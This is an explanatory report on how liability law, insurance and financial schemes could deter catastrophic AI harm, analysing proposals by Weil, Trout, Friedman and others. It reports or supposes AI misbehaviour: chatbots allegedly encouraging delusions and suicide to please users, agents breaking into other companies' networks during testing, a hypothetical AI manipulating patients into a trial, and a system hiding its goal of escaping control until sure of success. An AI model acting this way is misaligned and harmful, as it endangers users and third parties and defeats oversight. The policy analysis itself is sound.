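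In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts because OpenAI had designed it to please its users. In one of the best-known suits, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, says OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that Raine had a history of mental illness. It also describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", which might take it outside product-liability law. US courts have not settled whether software is a product.

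More suits followed in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued, claiming that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for her to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

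The case most relevant to a catastrophe is probably the suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. Like the victims in the pathogen scenario, Adams was a third party killed by a user's violent act. In a related federal suit by Soelberg's estate, a judge ruled in April 2026 that both cases could continue at once, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

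These cases show that people can take AI developers to court and force them to answer detailed allegations about their safety decisions. That may matter even without large awards, since Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage often deters companies more than financial losses do. The cases are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The plaintiffs usually have the conversations they say caused the harm, and they allege that the chatbot pushed a vulnerable person towards it. A terrorist, by contrast, would already intend to kill, might destroy his records and could have used several models.

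A ruling that chatbots are products would also help only some catastrophe victims. Product liability applies when a company sells or distributes something, so it generally would not cover harm from a stolen model or from an agent that a developer used only internally, though negligence could cover both.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI

Weil's main proposal is to extend an old form of strict liability to frontier AI. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay if a bystander is hurt as a result, even if he took every reasonable precaution. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and remain very risky even when people do them carefully. Weil thinks training and releasing powerful systems that nobody fully understands belongs in the same category.

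In the pathogen scenario, the families would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless or that a particular missing precaution would have stopped the attack, but they would still have to show that the model had made the attack possible. The greatest effect might be on whether a developer releases a model. If the best available safeguards were not good enough, a developer that expected to pay for the harm would have a reason to wait for better ones. A negligence standard based on best practice, by contrast, might let it release the model anyway.

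Judges might be reluctant to adopt this approach because they have usually applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to companies that sell them. Under a leading modern summary of the law, an activity also cannot be abnormally dangerous if it is in common use, and more companies are likely to develop models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could ignore both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which AI systems to cover. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be hard to draw a line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself and one that can find weaknesses in complicated software, since they differ mainly in degree. A legislature could avoid this problem by basing liability on the harm, for example by covering any AI-enabled attack that killed at least 50 people.

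### Would strict liability stop useful work?

Opponents of strict liability argue that a developer would have to pay for all the harm from its models but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot feature that answers questions about drug doses earns a company $20 million, saves patients $200 million and causes $50 million of harm. Under strict liability, the company would remove the feature to avoid a $30 million loss, even though the feature leaves society $170 million better off. Under negligence, the company could keep the feature if it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that liability probably drove some vaccine makers out of the market, even though vaccines are extremely valuable.

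Weil replies that customers would pay higher prices for AI that was worth its risks, and that governments could subsidise benefits that developers cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would solve the problem, because a company that received a general grant for AI research would still save $30 million by removing the feature. The government would have to subsidise that feature specifically, and it could not do this for everything a general-purpose model can do.

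This is a good argument against making developers strictly liable for every harm, but it is weaker for catastrophes. Few legitimate customers need help making a deadly pathogen, so a developer could restrict that ability without affecting many of them. Weil and Arnold add that excessive litigation is least likely when the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as it would be for extreme harm. Cybersecurity is harder, because an ability that helps criminals break into a network may also help its owner defend it.

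Strict liability could also work badly when the harm is larger than the company's assets. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can do nothing or choose one of three levels of protection. His figures imply the following costs:

| Protection | Cost | Probability of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
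|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer would choose basic protection, which is cheapest for it but leaves society much worse off than comprehensive protection would. A negligence rule could do somewhat better. If courts treated advanced protection as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing. But if courts required comprehensive protection, the developer would still choose basic protection and risk bankruptcy, because that would cost it $60 million instead of $200 million.

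The advantage of negligence in this example also depends on the company's size. If the developer had more than $37.5 billion in assets, it would have enough to lose to choose comprehensive protection under strict liability too. Anthropic's share sale alone raised more than twice that amount. The objection is therefore more serious for smaller developers, or for catastrophes that would cost trillions of dollars.

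### Open-weight models

Strict liability would be especially burdensome for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it, and usually cannot see how they use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. But open-weight models let independent researchers study AI safety and let people use AI without sending private data to a large company. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits these models better because a court could consider whether the benefits of a particular release justified its risks.

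Developers also have reason to be more careful before releasing a model that they can't withdraw if it proves dangerous. Weil thinks the original developer could plausibly be liable for harm from a somewhat modified version of its model. A sensible rule might make the developer responsible for changes it should have expected, such as users removing a weak safeguard, but not for a hospital's careless attempt to turn the model into a diagnostic tool.

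The developer of an open-weight model might be less likely to pay damages than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Such a company can record what each customer does, and those records could help victims prove their case. If a terrorist ran a downloaded model on his own computer, the victims' families might never learn which model he had used. Strict liability could then reward a developer for choosing the less traceable way to release its model. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find that choice unreasonable.

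Some harms from open-weight releases would be beyond the reach of any liability rule. Weil gives the example of a company whose release helps competitors catch up, which leads other developers to rush out dangerous products. Victims of those products could not realistically sue the first company. Damages would also be difficult to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurred.

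### A statutory duty of care

A legislature could strengthen negligence law instead of replacing it. A statute could state that frontier developers owe the public a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, theft of their models and harm by their own agents. Judges would then have much less freedom to dismiss a case by deciding that no duty existed. The statute could also allow compensation for some purely financial losses.

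The final version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. SB 53 mentions due care only in its findings. Schwarcz and Wolff report that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told NBC News that SB 1047 had been more about liability and SB 53 was more about transparency.

Critics could reasonably say that a statutory duty would mostly repeat what the common law already requires, and that victims' families would still have to prove breach and causation. The statute would be most useful where judges might otherwise make an exception to the duty, as they have for some sellers of dangerous products. It would not help much if nobody could agree on what a careful developer should have done.

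### Presumptions of causation

Under a different reform, the court would presume that the missing filter had caused the harm if the families proved that the developer had carelessly left it out and that an attack of the kind it was meant to block had followed. The developer could escape liability by showing that the filter would have made no difference. This would encourage developers to keep good records of how their models are used, since they would need those records in court.

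But a presumption might replace too little liability with too much. If the filter would have stopped 30 of 100 similar attacks, but nobody can tell which 30, the developer would pay for none under the usual standard of proof and for all 100 under a presumption it could not rebut. Damages would match the harm the filter would have prevented if the developer paid 30% of the losses in each case. US courts have occasionally divided liability in a similar way. When women could not identify which company had made a drug that injured them, some courts made each manufacturer pay according to its market share. A fair share would be harder to calculate for an AI developer, because experts would have to estimate how often a safeguard would have worked.

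### The AI LEAD Act and bills to limit liability

Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, settling a question the chatbot cases have left open, and let people harmed by those systems sue in federal court. According to PolicyRisk, they could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a product that was dangerous when sold. A product that broke a safety law would count as defective, and in some incidents a court could infer a defect without direct proof.

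The bill would help victims show that a model was defective, but they would still have to prove that the defect caused their harm. It would also limit a developer's strict liability when another company made major unauthorised changes to the system, which partly addresses the concern about open-weight models. State law would still apply unless it conflicted with the federal law, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This matters for catastrophes because the bill's main liability provisions, as listed in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), concern harm to businesses and consumers. Victims of an agent that a developer never sold would probably still have to rely on state negligence law.

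Two more senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but it was still in the Judiciary Committee in June, according to WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act*. Of the selected federal AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is about intimate images published without consent, had become law by 3 August.

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish certain technical information from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their products. It focuses on professional errors, whereas Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, addressed catastrophes. Under the Illinois bill, a frontier developer that had published the required safety documents would not be liable for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or for at least $1 billion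 in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. In the pathogen scenario, the families would then have to prove that the developer was at least reckless, rather than merely careless.

Weil and Arnold oppose liability shields that a company can earn through transparency or outside evaluation alone. They say such shields would be historically unusual and would leave developers little reason to take any safety measure that the law did not expressly require.

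### European law

The Product Liability Directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 explicitly covers AI. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or on a company's servers. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

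European families would therefore have some advantages over American ones in the pathogen scenario. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm, so the killer's crime would not protect a developer whose model was defective. The directive also stops countries from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, which the old law allowed at no less than €70 million. But the families would still have to persuade a court that a model was defective because a determined criminal could get round its safeguards. In most member states, the developer could also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

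The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and some loss of data. Companies cannot claim under it, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. If an AI-enabled cyberattack destroyed an electricity company's equipment, people injured in the resulting blackout might have a claim, but the company would have to rely on national law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

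In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what its AI system did, courts would have presumed the causal link. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. Europeans whose claims fall outside product liability must therefore rely on national negligence laws, which vary by country.

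## How can liability deter harm that no company could pay for?

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve the probability and so prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, which makes it well worth its price to society. But a developer with $50 billion in assets cannot lose more than that. Even if the developer were certain to lose in court after a catastrophe, the safeguard would lower its expected payments only from $50 million a year to $25 million, so it would not pay for the safeguard.

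Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay all the damages a court could award. The damages it cannot pay do not deter it. Stricter liability would not help, because the example assumes the victims always win. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $600 billion to lose.

Economists have noticed an opposing effect, which is that spending on safety leaves a company with less money to lose to victims, and this makes safety slightly cheaper. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that this hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, the effect is worth $150,000 a year, a 0.05% chance of losing $300 million less.

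Cristian Trout, who wrote that article, also asked whether real AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, but many start-ups probably could not. Trout concluded that other problems, such as the race for market share, distort developers' choices more than being judgment-proof does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but much less so for a $1 trillion one.

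### Evidence from polluting industries

The best evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose comes from pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' hazardous waste. The ruling changed the law only in parts of the country where appeals courts had protected parents less. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5–9% where protection increased, driven by the less solvent subsidiaries. Investment in pollution control fell, but there was no evidence that production changed, which suggests that the companies made the same amount of goods with less care.

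Companies may also move dangerous work into firms with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, which gives an employer time to restructure before anyone sues. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries, and suggested that larger firms were spinning off hazardous tasks to protect their assets.

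*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later analysis of pollution laws, only partly supports the earlier finding. It compared US states that introduced strict liability for hazardous waste at different times. After accounting for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted strict liability, it found that the policy reduced the number and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown.

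Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a larger effect, with each extra layer of companies in a corporate group associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This evidence is weaker than the *Bestfoods* comparison because groups with many layers may differ from simpler ones in other ways.

Training costs too much for a frontier developer to easily hand it to a tiny firm, but the developer could more easily have a subsidiary with few assets run risky tests or release a dangerous product. The pollution studies suggest that some companies would do this, but also that liability still reduces harm when companies can escape part of it. None of the studies covers a disaster that would by itself bankrupt the company responsible, where the incentive to take care would be even weaker.

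### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. After a near miss, a court would award punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the actual injuries. Weil's aim is to "pull forward" the liability that a court could never enforce after the catastrophe itself.

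Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. The patients could sue for their injuries. But the people who released the system also risked greater harm, because they could not have been confident that it would misbehave only in this limited way.

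In the $1 trillion example, the developer could not pay $950 billion of the harm. At a probability of 0.1% a year, that leaves $950 million of expected harm that it does not bear. Suppose near misses have a yearly probability of 10%, and the safeguard halves that too. Courts could then close the gap by charging $9.5 billion for each near miss:

| Developer's expected yearly payments | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
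|---|---|---|---|
| For catastrophes | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| For near misses | $950 million | $475 million | $475 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |

The developer would now buy the $300 million safeguard. It could also afford the damages, since each near miss would cost it less than a fifth of its assets. Liability might work without a near miss ever happening, because expecting to pay for one is enough to change the developer's choice.

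This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the yearly probability of a near miss were 1% instead of 10%, courts would have to charge $95 billion for each one, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges this limit and calculates that punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that loss if there were 10.

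### How courts would set the amount

Weil does not give judges a list of events that count as near misses. Any injury for which a court can award compensation would count, to the extent that preventing it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets out a formula for the punitive damages owed to one victim:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

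N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, which is $950 million in the example. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries the system might cause.

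If a near miss did $100 million of harm to one victim and had a 10% chance of happening, the expected compensable harm was $10 million. With EP equal to EA, the formula gives $950 million × (100 ÷ 10), or $9.5 billion. But Weil also says that finding CT means estimating how much harm the system actually did. That would make CT $100 million and the award only $950 million. The developer would pay this in one year out of ten, so its incentive would be a tenth of what it should be. To set the right award, a court would have to estimate the probability of the near miss as well as that of the catastrophe.

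Weil expects juries to choose a figure after hearing from rival experts. Evaluators could test whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it was to do so. They would have to judge the risk as it should have looked when the developer trained or released the model. Experts could still disagree widely. If one put the yearly probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, the damages for a near miss would be $950 million by the first estimate and $95 billion by the second.

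Asked about unreliable juries in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil replied that juries would only have to be roughly right on average, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay. This is a good answer if juries' mistakes are random. If they consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk, the error would be hard to detect, because there would be no record of catastrophes to check their estimates against. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that developers would learn little from such awards about what to fix, and might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety measures.

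Developers might also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, a $50 million filter might halve the number of near misses but leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. If courts still charged $9.5 billion for each near miss, the filter would save the developer $475 million a year. Buying the real safeguard as well would then save only another $262.5 million, so the developer would no longer pay $300 million for it. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a potential problem. His formula could solve it by raising the charge to $19 billion for each remaining near miss, but only if the court knew that the filter hadn't changed the chance of a catastrophe.

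### Limits on punitive damages

Current US law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that took the usual precautions would rarely be found malicious or reckless, even if the precautions were inadequate. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the ratio of punitive damages to ordinary compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

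A charge of $9.5 billion for a near miss that did $100 million of harm would be 95 times the compensation. If courts allowed only nine times, the developer would pay $900 million. The safeguard would then save it $70 million a year in total, far less than the $300 million cost. The Court has let judges consider harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, which Weil could cite. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who were not part of the case. Most of the people a near miss endangers would not be part of the case either.

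Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to make the changes he wants. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a clear statute might address some of the constitutional concerns by giving developers fair warning. But he said that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He is more hopeful about a time when politicians are considering a pause or ban on advanced AI, because making companies pay for risk would then look moderate.

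### A reason to hide near misses

A developer that expected to pay $9.5 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason to keep it secret or avoid looking for it. Under Weil's scheme, a review like the one in which Anthropic discovered its agents' break-ins could expose a company to billions in damages. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would do little to make the company report what it found.

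Victims, such as the patients in the clinical trial, would reveal some near misses, but a company might never learn that an AI agent had entered its network. Courts could raise damages to make up for the cases that stayed hidden, but this would give developers more reason to hide them. They could instead halve the damages for developers that reported promptly. In the example, a developer that reported a near miss would then pay $4.75 billion, but concealing it would still cost less on average if the chance of discovery were below 50%. The scheme would probably also need a large separate penalty for concealment and rewards for whistleblowers. Without them, it could deprive other developers and the government of the information they most need.

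### The Hugging Face break-in

It is unclear whether the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, would qualify for punitive damages. Soon afterwards, Weil (2026) wrote in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the incident had revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which would also play a part in the worst scenarios. He did not say whether it would qualify, but it fits his theory fairly well because an AI system did something its developer had not intended and harmed another company.

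OpenAI could argue that its agents were only trying to complete a test and came nowhere near killing anyone. Weil accepts that a developer may have risked little if it had good reason to believe that its system had narrow or short-term goals, though he doubts that most developers could prove this. Damages would depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the test had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $1 million, but if the chance was one in a thousand, it was $1 billion.

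Hugging Face would also have to win an ordinary claim first. Its losses may have been purely financial, which negligence law seldom covers, and current law would require proof of malice or recklessness before a jury could consider punitive damages. The break-in would probably count as a near miss under Weil's proposal, but the case would be difficult under current law.

### Charging for risk in advance

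Trout would charge developers for uninsurable risk without waiting for a near miss. Any company training a model above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. In the example, a fee that reflected the harm the developer could not pay for would be $950 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce it by $475 million.

The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, then survey experts and developers about how likely each one is. It would pay respondents more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for someone who expects most other people to answer honestly. A developer would still want to understate the risk to reduce its fee, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

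This would give developers a clearer and steadier signal than an occasional jury award. But the experts could all be wrong even if they answer honestly, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. The fee works like a tax on AI risk, so Weil and Arnold's objection about measurement applies to it. Near-miss damages have almost the same problem, because a jury would need to estimate the same probability of catastrophe.

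### Shared residual liability

Another option is to make other developers pay what the responsible company cannot. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) bases this idea on the state funds through which US insurers cover a failed insurer's debts. A court would first find one developer liable, and that developer would normally pay until it had nothing left. The other frontier developers would then cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying larger shares.

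If the other developers in the example had $750 billion between them, they could be liable for that much of the damage from a rival's catastrophe. The rival's safeguard would then save them $375 million a year in expected payments. The rival would still save only $25 million, because it cannot lose more than its $50 billion. It would have no more reason than before to buy the safeguard alone, but the others would have good reason to pressure it or help pay. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on common practices and set up insurance funds that charge careless members more. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so they could cooperate without fear of prosecution.

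Making other developers share the bill could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Friedman would therefore make the responsible developer exhaust its own assets first, which would leave its incentive to prevent harm no weaker than it is now. He also considers exceptions for a company whose failure would disrupt important safety work or let less scrupulous companies buy its technology. These exceptions would weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm. For example, if other developers started paying once damages passed $20 billion, the safeguard would save the responsible company only $10 million a year.

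A more serious difficulty is that rivals may not be able to tell how careful a developer is, because it has good reasons to keep its research secret from them. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the size of a company's models and its AI revenue, but these mostly measure how big a developer is. A developer that bought the $300 million safeguard might owe the same share as before. Each company would also prefer to leave the monitoring to the others. Shared liability would probably work best if outside evaluators could inspect every developer and their findings affected what each one owed.

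Even the whole AI industry might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the government pay for losses beyond what insurers and the industry can cover, as it does for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. In return, the government could require stronger security or charge developers a premium. Without such conditions, government coverage would compensate victims but give developers no new reason to prevent the harm.

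### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors each year for bearing the risk. If a specified AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damages.

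The yearly payment would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so a developer with better safeguards would pay less. Each developer would have to disclose information and accept audits so that investors could judge the risk. Others could also use the price. For example, a court assessing a near miss could look at how much investors had demanded to insure against something worse.

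AI Frontiers suggests that investors who expect to lose 2% of their money a year might ask for a yearly payment of 10–14%, because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. The main objection is that even $500 million would cover only 0.05% of the harm in the $1 trillion example. If investors again asked for five to seven times their expected loss, a 0.1% chance of disaster would mean a yearly payment of 0.5–0.7% of the money invested. The safeguard would halve this payment, saving the developer at most $1.75 million a year on a $500 million bond. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, but that would still provide only a small part of the missing incentive.

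Investors may also demand a higher return for AI risk than for hurricane risk, because an AI disaster would probably also lower the price of technology shares. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but this would add to the cost. The bonds would also have to specify what triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would trigger payment quickly but might not correspond to real harm. Paying out when losses across the industry passed a certain level would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but it would weaken each company's reason to be careful. A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy cover for damages it would never pay, so a large market would probably depend on the government making the bonds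 compulsory.

### When no court could act

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to sue or no functioning court to hear the case. Shared liability cannot deter human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Catastrophe bonds would not help either, because investors would lose everything in an extinction whether or not they had bought the bonds, and so would have no reason to charge more for that risk. A payment would influence a developer only if it were due before the catastrophe, as Trout's fees and Weil's near-miss damages would be.

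Even a small risk of extinction can represent more expected harm than a developer could pay for. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would represent $80 billion of expected harm. A developer with $50 billion could not pay that for a single near miss. Under current law, damages could instead be too low, because almost every state compensates only for losses people suffered before dying and losses to their survivors, not for the loss of life itself. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil thinks judges would refuse to apply it that way, but he would like legislatures to change it.

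The most dangerous AI systems might also produce no near misses. A system with the goal of escaping human control could behave well until it was confident of succeeding, so nobody would have a reason to sue before then. Weil admits that his proposal would give developers too little incentive to prevent this kind of catastrophe. If there were strong reasons to think warnings were unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval for AI systems, as the United States does for new drugs.

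## How could insurers change a developer's safety practices?

An insurer loses money if a developer it covers causes a disaster, so it has a reason to insist on a better safety plan. Scholars call this "regulation by insurance". But an insured developer also has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay. Insurance makes a developer safer only if the insurer's demands reduce risk by more than the coverage increases it.

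### The life of a policy

Suppose a law required a frontier developer to carry $2 billion of liability cover for certain catastrophes. The developer's application would probably include its safety plan, its test results and a list of past incidents. Developers now choose much of what they tell outsiders about safety, but an insurer could reject an application that left out something important. If the developer lied, the insurer could later refuse to pay.

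The insurer would first have to deal with adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Their expected annual losses are $20 million and $60 million. An insurer that could not tell them apart might charge each of them $40 million. If cover were voluntary, the careful developer might go without, and the insurer would lose an average of $20 million a year on the careless one. Mandatory cover would keep the careful developer in the market. A second insurer that had inspected both companies could then win the careful developer's business by charging it $30 million.

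Overconfidence may be a bigger problem than adverse selection. Cristian Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, so the developers that most underestimate their risks might be the ones without cover. Making cover mandatory would solve both problems.

Insurers usually assess risk from past losses, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study. Weil expects them to look instead at how much computing power a developer uses for training, how its models perform in safety tests and how widely it deploys them. An insurer could hire specialists to assess these factors, and it would lose money if their assessments were too generous. A vague promise to test "as appropriate" would be hard to price, so a developer could expect a better offer if it named its tests and said what results would stop a release. This would partly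 offset the incentive that negligence law gives developers to write vague plans.

An insurer's premium covers the expected loss plus the insurer's costs, a profit and a charge for uncertainty. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6–10% of the amount covered each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year, even if the developer had only a 1% chance of a full claim that year, which is an expected loss of $3 million. Weil calls the charge for uncertainty a "tax on opacity", since a developer could reduce it by letting the insurer see more.

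Insurance can create moral hazard, because an insured developer has less reason to prevent losses. In the earlier example, an incident that would cost $10 billion has a 10% chance of happening each year. A $300 million measure halves that chance, which saves a fully liable developer an expected $500 million. If the developer had full insurance at a fixed price, the measure would save it nothing. If it had to pay the first $2 billion of any loss as a deductible, the measure would save it $100 million, which is still too little to justify buying it. But if the insurer also cut the premium to match the lower risk, the developer would save another $400 million and would buy the measure. A deductible works even if the insurer knows nothing about AI safety, whereas a discount requires the insurer to recognise a good safeguard.

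Insurers also exclude some losses from coverage. Excluding deliberate wrongdoing leaves the developer responsible for it, but an exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to prevent the loss. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so insurers have little reason to ask developers about these risks.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer unless it takes certain precautions, just as cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication. Such conditions could make parts of a safety plan contractually binding. If Anthropic's cover had depended on the safety pledge it withdrew in February 2026, the company would have had to persuade its insurer to accept the change or find another. If the law had also required it to have cover, it could not have operated legally without doing one or the other.

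The insurer can lose money for as long as the policy lasts, so it has a reason to keep checking the developer's safety practices. Weil proposes one-year policies that cover a developer's whole business instead of a single model. The insurer would reassess the risk during the year if the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights or found capabilities beyond those it had already tested. Inspectors could also find out whether staff were following the safety plan, which the public usually can't do.

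At renewal, the insurer would reprice the policy based on what it had learned. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 might have raised the premiums of all four developers, even if none of the victims sued. A developer would want to hide such incidents, as it would if courts awarded damages for near misses, but it could lose its cover if an inspector found out.

An insurer might refuse to pay for a catastrophe if the developer had broken the policy's conditions. The threat of refusal would encourage the developer to follow its safety plan, but an actual refusal would leave the victims with only the developer's own assets to claim. A law could instead require the insurer to pay the victims first, then let it try to recover the money from the developer.

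One-year policies work less well when harm comes long after the decision that made it possible. If a developer released an open-weight model in 2027 and a terrorist used it in 2030, the insurer that assessed the release might not be the one that paid. Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle with such long delays, because by the time claims arrive, a higher premium can no longer change the behaviour that caused them.

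### Why catastrophes might suit insurers

To predict when insurance reduces harm, Trout first asks why a company takes too little care before it is insured, because an insurer can only improve on incentives that are already poor. He then asks whether insurers would do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but it did not fund his research.

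Trout thinks insurance is most useful against rare disasters that hurt people other than the developer's customers. A chatbot that invents facts annoys its users, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But hardly any customers will leave because a model might one day escape from a test and attack strangers' computers. Research into preventing such an escape would take money away from competing for market share, and competitors could use the results for free. A disaster could also turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did with nuclear power in the United States, yet each developer would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Overconfidence adds to these problems, because the founder most willing to rush ahead may also be the one who most underestimates the danger.

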